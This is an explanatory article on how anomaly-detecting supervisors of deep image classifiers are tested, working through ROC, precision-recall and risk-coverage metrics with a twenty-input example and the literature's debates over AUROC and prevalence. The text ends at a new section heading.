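# Evaluating anomaly detectors that supervise deep networks: ROC, precision-recall and risk-coverage curves together

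## What a supervisor does and what can go wrong

A supervisor is a detector that runs alongside a deep neural network and accepts or rejects each input. The network's output is used only if the supervisor accepts the input; otherwise a fallback takes over. Deep neural networks are models with many layers of simple arithmetic units that learn a task from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Most work on supervisors concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. These classifiers do well on pictures that resemble their training data, but they can be badly wrong on other pictures without any outward sign.

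Engineers want a supervisor wherever an undetected mistake by the network could hurt somebody, as in self-driving cars, surgical robots and drones making an emergency landing in a city. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) found that the literature also calls supervisors safety monitors, safety kernels, safety managers and safety bags. Supervisors need careful testing because one can be very good at detecting unfamiliar inputs and still miss most of the network's mistakes on familiar ones.

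### High confidence on unfamiliar inputs

The last step of most classifiers is the softmax function. The layers before it produce one raw number per class, the logit, and softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

The largest of these probabilities is usually called the network's confidence. It is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, partly because the probabilities sum to 1 over only the classes in the training data, which leaves none for "none of these". A cat-dog classifier given a picture of an airplane will therefore output "cat" or "dog". Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, trace this limitation to the closed nature of softmax.

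The exponential in the softmax turns modest gaps between logits into near-certainty. With three classes and logits of 5, 1 and 1, the top class gets a probability of about 96%. Doubling the logits raises that to 99.9%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

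Nothing in a cat-dog classifier's training pushes it to assign 50% to each class when it is shown an airplane. The network learns whatever features separate cats from dogs, and if the airplane has some of the dog-like ones, the network confidently outputs "dog". Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. The network's internal representations of the dogs largely overlapped with those of the cats, because the training task had never required it to distinguish them.

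*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) also proves that scaling up almost any input makes a ReLU network nearly certain of its prediction. ReLUs are common units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones unchanged. A network built from them divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. When almost any input is multiplied by a larger and larger number, it eventually enters one region and never leaves. From then on the gaps between the logits grow linearly with the multiplier, and softmax drives the top probability towards 100%. The proof assumes that no two classes share the same linear part in that region, which is hardly a restriction for a normally trained network. It also assumes that inputs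 can grow without limit. Pixel values can't, so the theorem does not directly apply to images, and the evidence for images comes from experiments like the ones above.

Adding an "anything else" class and training on examples of it is only a partial repair. Bendale and Boult object that nobody can collect examples of every unknown thing, and Li and colleagues tested what happens with a partial collection. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which are rather like cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

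### The threshold and the fallback

While a network is in use, the right answer is usually unavailable, so a supervisor cannot check the output against it. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, describes how monitoring tools instead use proxies, such as a change in the incoming data. A supervisor's proxy is the anomaly score, a number computed for each input that is higher for inputs less like the training data. Engineers choose a threshold in advance, and the supervisor rejects any input that scores above it and accepts the rest.

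What happens after a rejection depends on the application. A hospital system might pass the scan to a doctor, and a car might rely on its other sensors or slow down. Ferreira and colleagues count this recovery step as half of a safety monitor's job, and they point out that it must not depend on getting a better answer from the network, because the network may have no correct answer to give. For example, if a dog runs in front of a car whose network has no class for dogs, every class the network can choose is wrong. Lowering the supervisor's threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also sends more ordinary ones to the fallback, and a car that slowed down for everything would be safe, but nobody would buy it.

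Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, proposed a common way to test these detectors. They were motivated by the car industry's safety standard for electronics and software, ISO 26262, which relies on techniques such as source code review. A reviewer cannot interpret hundreds of millions of trained weights by reading them. They wanted a supervisor that would redirect control to a "safe track", a fallback written without machine learning that engineers could certify by conventional means. To compare supervisors, they keep the supervised network fixed and draw four plots: the ROC curve (outliers caught against inliers wrongly rejected), the precision-recall curve (the share of rejections that are really outliers against the share of outliers caught), the distributions of anomaly scores for inliers and outliers, and the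 risk-coverage curve (the network's error rate on accepted inputs against the share of inputs accepted). They also report seven numbers, two of which are the areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves. TPR05 is the share of outliers caught when the supervisor rejects 5% of inliers, P95 is the precision when it catches 95% of outliers, and FNR95 is the share of outliers it misses when it rejects 95% of inliers. The last two are shares of all inputs accepted: CBPL, at which the network regains the accuracy it had on inliers alone, and CBFAD, at which no outlier is accepted. The six test cases pair handwritten digits with characters from other alphabets, the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset with those of Tiny ImageNet, simulated sunny highways with fog and with city streets, and real dry daytime driving with night and with rain. In the paper, they tried a softmax supervisor on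 one of these cases and an autoencoder on two.

### Five ways to compute the score

The supervisor that needs the least computation uses only the softmax output, with $1 - \max_k p_k$ as its anomaly score. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this maximum softmax probability method despite their result with noise, because misclassified and unfamiliar inputs tend to get lower top probabilities than correctly classified ones, even when both are high. Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still rated it a hard-to-beat baseline.

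*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduces ODIN, which improves the same signal in two ways. ODIN divides the logits by a constant called the temperature (1,000 in one test), and it shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability. The shift tends to raise that probability more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between their scores.

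OpenMax, by Bendale and Boult, uses activations from one layer earlier. For each class, it averages the activations of correctly classified training images, then fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances from that average. When a new input lies far from the averages of its top-scoring classes, OpenMax moves part of their score to an added "unknown" class. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) describes a version that rejects an input if "unknown" is the most probable class or if the highest probability falls below a set minimum.

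The Mahalanobis supervisor of Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fits a bell-shaped Gaussian cloud to each class in the network's feature space, with one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes. The anomaly score is the squared distance from the input's features $f(x)$ to the nearest class mean $\mu_c$, measured in units of the cloud's own spread:

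$$\min_c \,(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

A variational autoencoder needs no access to the supervised network. Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced it in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. An encoder network compresses an input into a short code, with some randomness, and a decoder network rebuilds the input from the code. The trained model also gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood of any image, and a supervisor can use the negative of that bound as its anomaly score.

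None of these scores directly measures whether an input comes from somewhere other than the training data. The softmax-based ones measure indecision among the known classes, and the Mahalanobis score measures how unusual the features are. Li and colleagues regard this mismatch as fatal. They tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and set each threshold to accept 95% of inliers. On average, the methods that use logits or softmax outputs let through more than 60% of the outliers. Autoencoders have a different weakness. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that models of this kind, trained on pictures of things like dogs, trucks and horses, gave a higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to the kind of picture they had trained on.

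"Fatal" seems too strong as a general verdict, since results vary greatly with the choice of data. At the same 95% setting, Lee and colleagues' method detected 90.9% of the outliers in one pairing of datasets where ODIN detected 45.6%. But no supervisor on this list is reliable enough to use without testing.

### True and false positives

An inlier is an input from the same source as the training data, and an outlier is one from elsewhere. With the outlier as the positive class, each decision has one of four results:

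| | Supervisor rejects | Supervisor accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Inlier | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

The true positive rate, TP / (TP + FN), is the share of outliers that the supervisor rejects. The false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the share of inliers that it rejects.

Much of the literature treats the inlier as positive instead, which makes the numbers easy to misread. Liang and colleagues, for example, report that ODIN cut the false positive rate from 34.7% to 4.3% at a true positive rate of 95%. Their false positive rate is the share of outliers that slipped through while 95% of inliers passed. With the outlier as positive, the same result is a rise in the true positive rate from 65.3% to 95.7% at a false positive rate of 5%, a measure called TPR05 in the 2019 framework.

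### Which inputs ought the supervisor to reject?

The four counts don't depend on whether the network's answer was right. Henriksson's doctoral thesis, *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (2023), calls this a drawback of traditional outlier detection. It matters because the network misclassifies some inliers, which are inputs from the familiar source. These are called wrong inliers, and the rest are correct inliers. Even the training set often contains wrong inliers, as *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes, because classifiers are rarely perfect on the data they learned from.

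One view is that a supervisor should reject outliers, and the other is that it should reject failures, meaning every input on which the network's output is wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) formalizes the second view by defining the perfect monitor for a network as one that rejects an input exactly when the network's output differs from the true answer. The perfect monitor is therefore specific to one network. Retraining the network will probably change which inputs the monitor should reject, even if the data stay the same.

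| Kind of input | If the job is to find outliers | If the job is to find failures |
|---|---|---|
| Correct inlier | accept | accept |
| Wrong inlier | accept | reject |
| Outlier that no available answer fits | reject | reject |
| Outlier that the network gets right | reject | accept |

The last row matters in practice. A foggy highway is an outlier for a network trained in sunshine, but the network may well label the cars correctly. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with vision-based landing, calls outlier detection at best a rough proxy for the network's actual errors. Henriksson and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by counting every output on an outlier as an error. That rule is clearly right for a digit classifier that receives a letter, but harsh for a CIFAR-10 classifier that receives Tiny ImageNet images, because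 the two datasets share some classes.

Ferreira and colleagues argue that a supervisor should detect failures rather than outliers, because the definition of an outlier is ambiguous, some outliers are harmless and some inliers are dangerous. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) adds that for most applications it is unrealistic to expect failures only from new classes of object. The case for detecting outliers is more practical. A tester can collect outliers without knowing anything about the network, and a correct answer on an input far from the training data may involve a good deal of luck. Even Ferreira and colleagues want the tests to include every type of threat, since a monitor that catches errors caused by one type may miss those caused by another.

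Whether a rejection counts as an error depends on what the supervisor is meant to detect. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, and Li and colleagues found that softmax-based scores mark them as uncertain. These photographs are inliers, so rejecting one is a false alarm if the supervisor is meant to detect outliers, but correct if it is meant to detect failures and the network has mislabelled the photograph.

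### Twenty inputs and two supervisors

Suppose a network receives 20 inputs, of which 15 are inliers and 5 are outliers. It misclassifies 3 of the inliers, and none of its available answers is correct for any outlier, so it fails on 8 inputs. Its accuracy is 80% on the inliers (12 of 15) and 60% on all inputs (12 of 20).

Supervisors A and B each rank the twenty inputs from least to most anomalous, with scores from 0.05 to 1.00 in steps of 0.05. Their rankings can differ, so the inlier at rank 2 under A may not be the one at rank 2 under B.

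| Rank | Anomaly score | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | correct inlier | correct inlier |
| 2 | 0.10 | correct inlier | wrong inlier |
| 3 | 0.15 | correct inlier | correct inlier |
| 4 | 0.20 | correct inlier | correct inlier |
| 5 | 0.25 | correct inlier | wrong inlier |
| 6 | 0.30 | correct inlier | correct inlier |
| 7 | 0.35 | correct inlier | correct inlier |
| 8 | 0.40 | correct inlier | wrong inlier |
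| 9 | 0.45 | correct inlier | correct inlier |
| 10 | 0.50 | outlier | outlier |
| 11 | 0.55 | correct inlier | correct inlier |
| 12 | 0.60 | correct inlier | correct inlier |
| 13 | 0.65 | correct inlier | correct inlier |
| 14 | 0.70 | outlier | outlier |
| 15 | 0.75 | wrong inlier | correct inlier |
| 16 | 0.80 | wrong inlier | correct inlier |
| 17 | 0.85 | outlier | outlier |
| 18 | 0.90 | wrong inlier | correct inlier |
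| 19 | 0.95 | outlier | outlier |
| 20 | 1.00 | outlier | outlier |

Both supervisors place the outliers at ranks 10, 14, 17, 19 and 20. They differ only in where they place the wrong inliers. A puts them at ranks 15, 16 and 18, among the inputs it scores as most anomalous, while B puts them at ranks 2, 5 and 8.

At a threshold of 0.80, both supervisors reject the four inputs at ranks 17 to 20. Three are outliers and one is an inlier, so A and B each have 3 true positives, 1 false positive, 2 false negatives and 14 true negatives. The false positive is the input at rank 18. The network's answer for this input is wrong under A, so the rejection blocks an error, but it is correct under B, so the fallback replaces a correct answer.

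## ROC and precision-recall curves: how well the score finds outliers

The four counts for A and B hold only at a threshold of 0.80, and comparing two supervisors at one threshold each may only show which is stricter. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve avoids this problem by plotting the true positive rate (TPR) against the false positive rate (FPR) at every possible threshold. The precision-recall curve does the same with precision and recall. Both curves depend only on the order of the scores and on which inputs are outliers. A and B place their outliers at the same ranks, so their curves are identical.

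### Building the ROC curve

The threshold starts so high that the supervisor rejects nothing, and each step lowers it just enough to reject one more input. The table lists these steps in order, omitting those in the middle of a run of inliers, where only the number of false positives increases.

| Threshold | Inputs rejected | TP | FP | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | undefined |
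| 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.85 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 40% | 6.7% | 67% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 60% | 6.7% | 75% |
| 0.70 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.65 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 80% | 20% | 57% |
| 0.50 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.45 | 11 | 5 | 6 | 100% | 40% | 45% |
| 0.00 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 100% | 100% | 25% |

Each row gives one point on the ROC curve, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the supervisor rejects nothing, and ends at the top right, where it rejects everything. It moves up by one fifth for each outlier rejected and right by one fifteenth for each inlier rejected. If every outlier scored higher than every inlier, the curve would run straight up the left edge and then along the top. Random scores would keep it near the diagonal.

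If an outlier and an inlier have the same score, the supervisor rejects both at once, and software that puts the outlier first will draw a curve that overstates how well the score finds outliers. According to Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, plotting tools normally average the two orders or use the less favourable one.

### The area as a count of pairs

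Each step to the right adds a column to the area under the curve. The column is one fifteenth wide, and its height is the share of outliers that the supervisor has already rejected, which are those that score higher than the inlier it is now rejecting. The total area is therefore the share of outlier-inlier pairs in which the outlier has the higher score.

The count is easier from the outliers' side. The outliers at ranks 20 and 19 score higher than all 15 inliers, the one at rank 17 scores higher than 14 of them, the one at rank 14 higher than 12, and the one at rank 10 higher than 9:

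$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{15+15+14+12+9}{5 \times 15} = \frac{65}{75} \approx 0.867$$

The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random inlier, with a tie counting as half. Sameni (2025) derives the same identity for continuous score distributions in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*. An AUROC of 0.5 means the scores are no better than chance at ranking outliers above inliers, and 1.0 means some threshold separates the two groups completely.

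An AUROC of 0.867 summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it does not mean that the supervisor catches 86.7% of outliers. An engineer who has to pick a threshold still needs to look at the curve. This AUROC also measures only how well the score finds outliers. The same count with failures in place of outliers gives the failure AUROC, on which A and B differ.

### TPR05, FPR95 and FNR95

An engineer who can send at most 5% of inliers to the fallback mostly cares about one point on the curve, TPR05 (the TPR at an FPR of 5%). With 15 inliers, a single false alarm raises the FPR to 6.7%, so the 5% limit allows none. A and B each catch two of the five outliers before their first false alarm, so their TPR05 is 40%.

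FPR95 starts from the other requirement. It is the FPR when the supervisor catches 95% of outliers. With five outliers, 95% means all five, and catching the one at rank 10 means also rejecting the six inliers above it. FPR95 is therefore 6 out of 15, or 40%. (That it equals TPR05 here is a coincidence.)

FNR95 is measured with the supervisor set to reject 95% of inliers, which is stricter than anyone would run it. It is the share of outliers that look more ordinary than nearly all the inliers. The example has no such outliers, so FNR95 is zero.

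Such outliers also occur with real supervisors. In 2019, Henriksson and colleagues tested their softmax supervisor on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 Tiny ImageNet images. The AUROC was 0.857, very close to the example's, and TPR05 was only 28.4%. FNR95 was 0.22%, so 22 outliers scored as low as the most familiar-looking 5% of inliers. A few of those 22 may have been pictures from classes the two datasets share.

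A supervisor can also have the higher AUROC but do worse at a particular point on the curve. A follow-up study, *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022), compared softmax, ODIN and OpenMax supervisors on four networks. On a 40-layer network with Tiny ImageNet as the outliers, ODIN had an AUROC of 87.8%, against 86.5% for plain softmax. But to catch 95% of the outliers, ODIN had to reject 62.9% of the inliers and softmax only 58.1%, so their ROC curves must cross. Crossing is common when the classifiers being compared are similar. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) cites a comparison in which a single classifier was best at every threshold on only one of ten datasets.

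### The same name for two different numbers

FPR95 means something else to the many authors who treat the inlier as the positive class.

| Positive class | Where the threshold sits | What FPR95 measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | the supervisor rejects 95% of outliers | share of inliers rejected | 40% |
| Inlier | the supervisor accepts 95% of inliers | share of outliers accepted | 60% |

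The 60% comes from accepting all 15 inliers, since accepting 14 would be only 93%. The threshold then has to sit above rank 18, so the supervisor also accepts the three outliers at ranks 10, 14 and 17. This rate is 100% minus TPR05, so a reader can convert one into the other. The two versions of FPR95 can't be converted this way because they are measured at different points on the curve.

The two versions of FPR95 also differ on real data. For the 2019 softmax supervisor, the inlier-positive FPR95 is 100% minus 28.4%, or about 72%. The outlier-positive FPR95 can be calculated from P95, the supervisor's precision when it catches 95% of outliers, which was 62.3%. At that point, 9,500 outliers make up 62.3% of the rejections, so the supervisor also rejects about 5,750 of the 10,000 inliers, giving an outlier-positive FPR95 of about 57%. Two papers could therefore correctly report FPR95 values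 of 72% and 57% for the same supervisor on the same images.

The outlier-positive version fixes the share of outliers caught and measures the share of inliers wrongly flagged, which is how a safety engineer is likely to think about the problem. The inlier-positive version lets a tester set the threshold from inliers alone, before collecting any outliers. Liang and colleagues' false positive rates for ODIN use the inlier-positive version.

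If the positive class is swapped and the scores are reversed, the AUROC stays the same because correctly ordered pairs stay correctly ordered. The area under the precision-recall curve changes, however, and by a large amount in the example.

### Building the precision-recall curve

Precision is the share of rejections that are outliers, TP / (TP + FP). Recall is another name for the true positive rate. The precision-recall curve plots precision on the vertical axis against recall on the horizontal axis, at the same thresholds as the ROC curve.

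The last column of the first table gives the precision at each point on the curve. Precision stays at 100% for the first two rejections, drops to 67% with the inlier at rank 18, and rises to 75% with the next outlier. The curve has this sawtooth shape because each rejected inlier lowers precision without changing recall, while each rejected outlier raises recall, and also raises precision unless it is already 100%. The curve always ends at a precision equal to the prevalence of outliers, 25% here, because the supervisor has then rejected every input. Random rejection gives the same precision on average at any recall, so the prevalence is also the baseline.

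The usual way to compute the area under the precision-recall curve is average precision, which is the mean, over all outliers, of the precision when each outlier joins the rejected group.

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{5}\left(\frac{1}{1}+\frac{2}{2}+\frac{3}{4}+\frac{4}{7}+\frac{5}{11}\right) \approx 0.755$$

The last fraction, 5 outliers in 11 rejections (45%), is also P95, because catching at least 95% of five outliers means catching all five. With inliers as the positive class, the same ranking has an average precision of 0.955, against a baseline of 0.75. Readers therefore need to know which class is positive to interpret a paper's "AUPRC" (area under the precision-recall curve).

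Joining the points with straight lines is fine on a ROC plot but wrong on a precision-recall plot. *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) shows why with an example. Suppose one threshold gives 5 true and 5 false positives and a lower one gives 10 true and 30 false positives, so precision falls from 50% to 25%. Between the two thresholds, each extra true positive adds an average of five false positives, so with 6 true positives there should be about 10 false positives and a precision of 37.5%. A straight line would give 45%. The error is largest when the known points are far apart. For a curve with only one measured point, on data with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, straight lines gave an area of 0.50, while the correct area was 0.031. Average precision avoids the problem by not interpolating.

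### How prevalence changes precision

The TPR is a share of outliers only and the FPR is a share of inliers only, so adding more inliers of the same kind to a test set should change neither. Precision mixes the two groups. Suppose a supervisor handles $n$ inputs and a share $\pi$ of them are outliers. It makes $\pi n \cdot \text{TPR}$ correct rejections and $(1-\pi) n \cdot \text{FPR}$ wrong ones, and the $n$ cancels:

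$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

Sameni reaches the same formula through Bayes' rule. At a threshold of 0.65, A and B have a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2. With those two rates held fixed, the precision depends entirely on how common outliers are:

| Prevalence | Precision at TPR 0.8 and FPR 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 25% | 57% |
| 10% | 31% |
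| 1% | 3.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% |

At 1% prevalence, 10,000 inputs contain 100 outliers and 9,900 inliers. The supervisor catches 80 outliers but also rejects 1,980 inliers, or about 25 false alarms for every real detection. The ROC curve is the same in every row.

Even a very good detector can raise many false alarms when positives are rare. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) describes a detector that catches every positive and wrongly flags only 1% of negatives. With one positive for every hundred negatives, half its detections are false alarms. In *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, Siblini et al. (2019) plotted curves for a single fraud-detection model on a test set with 0.3% fraud and on a balanced sample. They point out that, of the usual area-under-the-curve metrics, only the area under the ROC curve is unaffected by the change in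 class balance.

Precision on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to false alarms in use. The 2019 softmax supervisor's P95 of 62.3% comes from a test in which half the inputs were outliers. At 1% prevalence, the same TPR of 95% and FPR of about 57% would give a precision of 1.6%. None of the six test cases in that framework has a prevalence below 32%. Henriksson and colleagues included the precision-recall curve because it is more informative on imbalanced data, then left it out of this test because the data were balanced. That is reasonable for describing the test, but the reason to want precision is to predict what will happen on the road, where inliers and outliers need not be balanced.

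The prevalence of outliers on the road is often unclear. It depends on what counts as an outlier. For a network trained only in daylight, every night-time image is one, so a car that often drives at night would meet many. Outliers also tend to come in stretches, for example during fog. On a clear day with no outliers, every rejection is a false alarm, so precision is zero however good the supervisor is. The FPR is then more useful. At 10 images a second, an FPR of 5% means 1,800 wrongly rejected images an hour.

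*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) recommends building a test set that measures the TPR and FPR precisely, rather than one with the right proportion of positives, and then using the formula to compute a precision-recall curve for each proportion testers might encounter. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) suggests plotting recall against one minus precision, so that these curves fit on the same axes as the ROC curve.

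This method has two limits. The first is sampling error. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) notes that the ROC curve is independent of the class ratio only with unlimited data. Getting even 50% precision at 1% prevalence and a TPR of 0.8 requires an FPR of about 0.8%. The framework's simulated highway test has 788 inliers, so the estimate would depend on about six misflagged images. In the twenty-input example, reweighting to 1% prevalence lowers the average precision from 0.755 to 0.43. Even 0.43 is too optimistic, because it assumes that the supervisor can catch two of the five outliers with no false alarms, and zero false alarms among 15 inliers is quite compatible with a true FPR of 10%.

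The formula also assumes that the outliers in deployment resemble those in the test. If the deployment outliers are harder to detect, the TPR will be lower, and adjusting for prevalence cannot correct that.

### The dispute over rare positives

Many researchers believe that precision-recall curves are better than ROC curves when positives are rare, an argument that goes back at least to Davis and Goadrich. When negatives greatly outnumber positives, a large rise in false positives barely changes the false positive rate, which divides by the number of negatives. Precision compares false positives with true positives, so it falls noticeably. On a cancer-detection dataset, two algorithms had similar-looking ROC curves close to the ideal corner, but the precision-recall plot showed that one was clearly better and that there was a lot of room for improvement.

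Saito and Rehmsmeier tested the argument by simulating scores for 1,000 positives and either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. For one simulated classifier, the threshold that caught half the positives produced 160 false positives in the balanced data and 1,600 in the imbalanced data. Precision fell from about 75% to about 25%, but the ROC curve did not change. A second simulated classifier had the same AUROC of 0.8 but ranked more positives at the top, and only the area under the precision-recall curve reflected this advantage.

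They also re-examined five programs that search genomes for microRNA genes, which code for short regulatory molecules. On a test set with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives, the program with the best AUROC (0.886) had an area under the precision-recall curve of only 0.054. Another program had a lower AUROC (0.772) but about twice the area under the precision-recall curve (0.106). Among 33 studies with large imbalanced datasets, 22 used ROC curves and 4 used precision-recall curves.

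These examples are a good reason to look at precision, but they don't show that the precision-recall area is better for choosing between two detectors. On a fixed test set, the two plots contain the same information, since each point on one corresponds to a point on the other (except at zero recall). Davis and Goadrich proved that if one curve is at least as high as another everywhere on the ROC plot, it is also at least as high everywhere on the precision-recall plot, and vice versa. At any given recall, the detector with the lower FPR has the higher precision, whatever the prevalence.

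Only the areas under the curves can put two detectors in opposite orders, because they weight the parts of the curve differently. Davis and Goadrich constructed an extreme example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. One ranking put just over half the positives near the top and had an AUROC of 0.813 and a precision-recall area of 0.514. The other had a higher AUROC, 0.875, but a precision-recall area of 0.038.

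McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) derived the difference in weighting in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. AUROC equals one minus the average FPR when the threshold is set at each positive's score. The precision-recall area has almost the same form, but it divides each FPR by the share of all inputs that score above that threshold and multiplies the result by the share of negatives. Few inputs score higher near the top of the ranking, so a false positive there gets much more weight.

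The twenty inputs show the effect. There are three places where an outlier sits directly below an inlier, and swapping either pair member for the other repairs one mistake:

| Swap | Gain in AUROC | Gain in average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks 17 and 18 | 0.013 | 0.050 |
| Ranks 14 and 15 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| Ranks 10 and 11 | 0.013 | 0.009 |

Each repair adds one correctly ordered pair out of 75, so each raises AUROC by the same amount. Average precision rises more than five times as much with the top repair as with the bottom one. But a supervisor is most likely to miss the outlier at rank 10.

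McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve should depend on which mistakes matter most, not on how rare the positives are. They recommend AUROC when missed positives matter most, as in cancer screening, or when the eventual use is unknown. They recommend the precision-recall area when false positives matter most, as when choosing a few candidate molecules to test in a laboratory. They also warn that the precision-recall area favours groups in which positives are common. In one simulation with two groups, at 5% and 1% prevalence, repeatedly picking the change that most improved the overall precision-recall area worsened the ranking within the 1% group. A supervisor tested on a mixture of conditions could have the same problem, improving mainly on the conditions that supplied the most outliers.

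Many papers repeat the usual claim without adequate support. In a search of more than 1.5 million papers, McDermott and colleagues found 424 that state it. Of these, 167 cite nothing, and another 135 cite only papers that do not make the claim. Papers most often misattribute it to Davis and Goadrich, who argued for the precision-recall curve but not for the area under it.

For supervisors, McDermott and colleagues seem to be right about the areas under the two curves. Missing an outlier is usually the worse error, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which is dominated by the top of the ranking, mostly rewards catching the easiest outliers. But AUROC only gives hard outliers the same weight as easy ones, and FPR95 tests them more directly. Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that an engineer deciding whether a supervisor is usable needs to know how many of its alarms will be real. That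 requires the precision at the intended threshold and expected prevalence, which neither area provides.

### Hand's objection to AUROC

Hand made a more basic criticism, which has nothing to do with rare positives. Let $c$ be the relative cost of missing an outlier and $1-c$ the relative cost of wrongly rejecting an inlier. The expected loss at a threshold $t$ is then

$$c\,\pi\,(1-\text{TPR}(t)) + (1-c)(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}(t)$$

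Anyone who knows $c$ can choose the threshold with the smallest loss. Usually nobody knows it exactly, so a natural summary is the smallest loss averaged over the plausible values of $c$. Hand showed that AUROC is equivalent to such an average, but one that weights each threshold by the share of all inputs, outliers and inliers together, that score there. Since every threshold is the best one for some value of $c$, the weights on the costs depend on the detector's own scores.

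Two supervisors with different score distributions are therefore evaluated under different assumptions about how bad a missed outlier is. Hand calls this nonsensical, because the harm from hitting a pedestrian, say, doesn't depend on which supervisor is installed. He compares it to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the heights. His alternative, the H measure, uses the same distribution of misclassification costs for every classifier. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2012) later changed the standard distribution to suit heavily unbalanced data.

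Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the objection applies only to one reading of AUROC. As the probability that a random positive ranks ahead of a random negative, it involves no costs and is perfectly coherent. Hand's result also assumes that users always choose the best threshold for their costs, which they think too optimistic, since the best threshold on validation data may not be the best on new data. They considered a user who takes the score of a randomly chosen input as the threshold. If all balances between the two kinds of error are equally likely, the expected loss is

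$$\frac{1-\text{AUROC}}{2} + \frac{1}{4}$$

which has the same form for every detector. It ranges from 0.25 for a perfect ranking to 0.75 for a completely reversed one, and is about 0.32 for A and B.

The reply shows that AUROC can measure loss, but only for a user who picks thresholds in a way no safety engineer would. Interpreting AUROC as a measure of ranking is safer. Hand's objection still applies to anyone who takes a higher AUROC to mean a lower loss in use. An engineer who knows the misclassification costs even roughly can apply the loss formula directly at the intended threshold, without computing the area under a curve.

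### What researchers publish now

AUROC remains the standard despite these arguments. The university lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) describe it as the most common metric for outlier detection, although any metric for two-class problems could be used.

The tests still mostly pair one public dataset with another. Researchers now often divide the outliers into "near" ones, which resemble the training data, and "far" ones, which don't. For a CIFAR-10 network, the near outliers might come from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes, and the far ones from images of handwritten digits or textures. Some paired datasets share classes, so testers have to remove the overlapping images first. The 2019 framework's tests used Tiny ImageNet without this step.

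Valdenegro-Toro reports an AUROC of 0.97 for one of the easiest pairings, a network trained on handwritten digits and tested on pictures of clothing. The anomaly score was the spread of the predicted probabilities, and it still put about 3% of outlier-inlier pairs in the wrong order. In Li and colleagues' 2025 tests on the much harder ImageNet data, methods based on logits or softmax outputs had an average TPR05 below 40%. If 1% of inputs were outliers, fewer than one rejection in thirteen at that threshold would be correct.

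## Score distributions: what the two detection curves leave out

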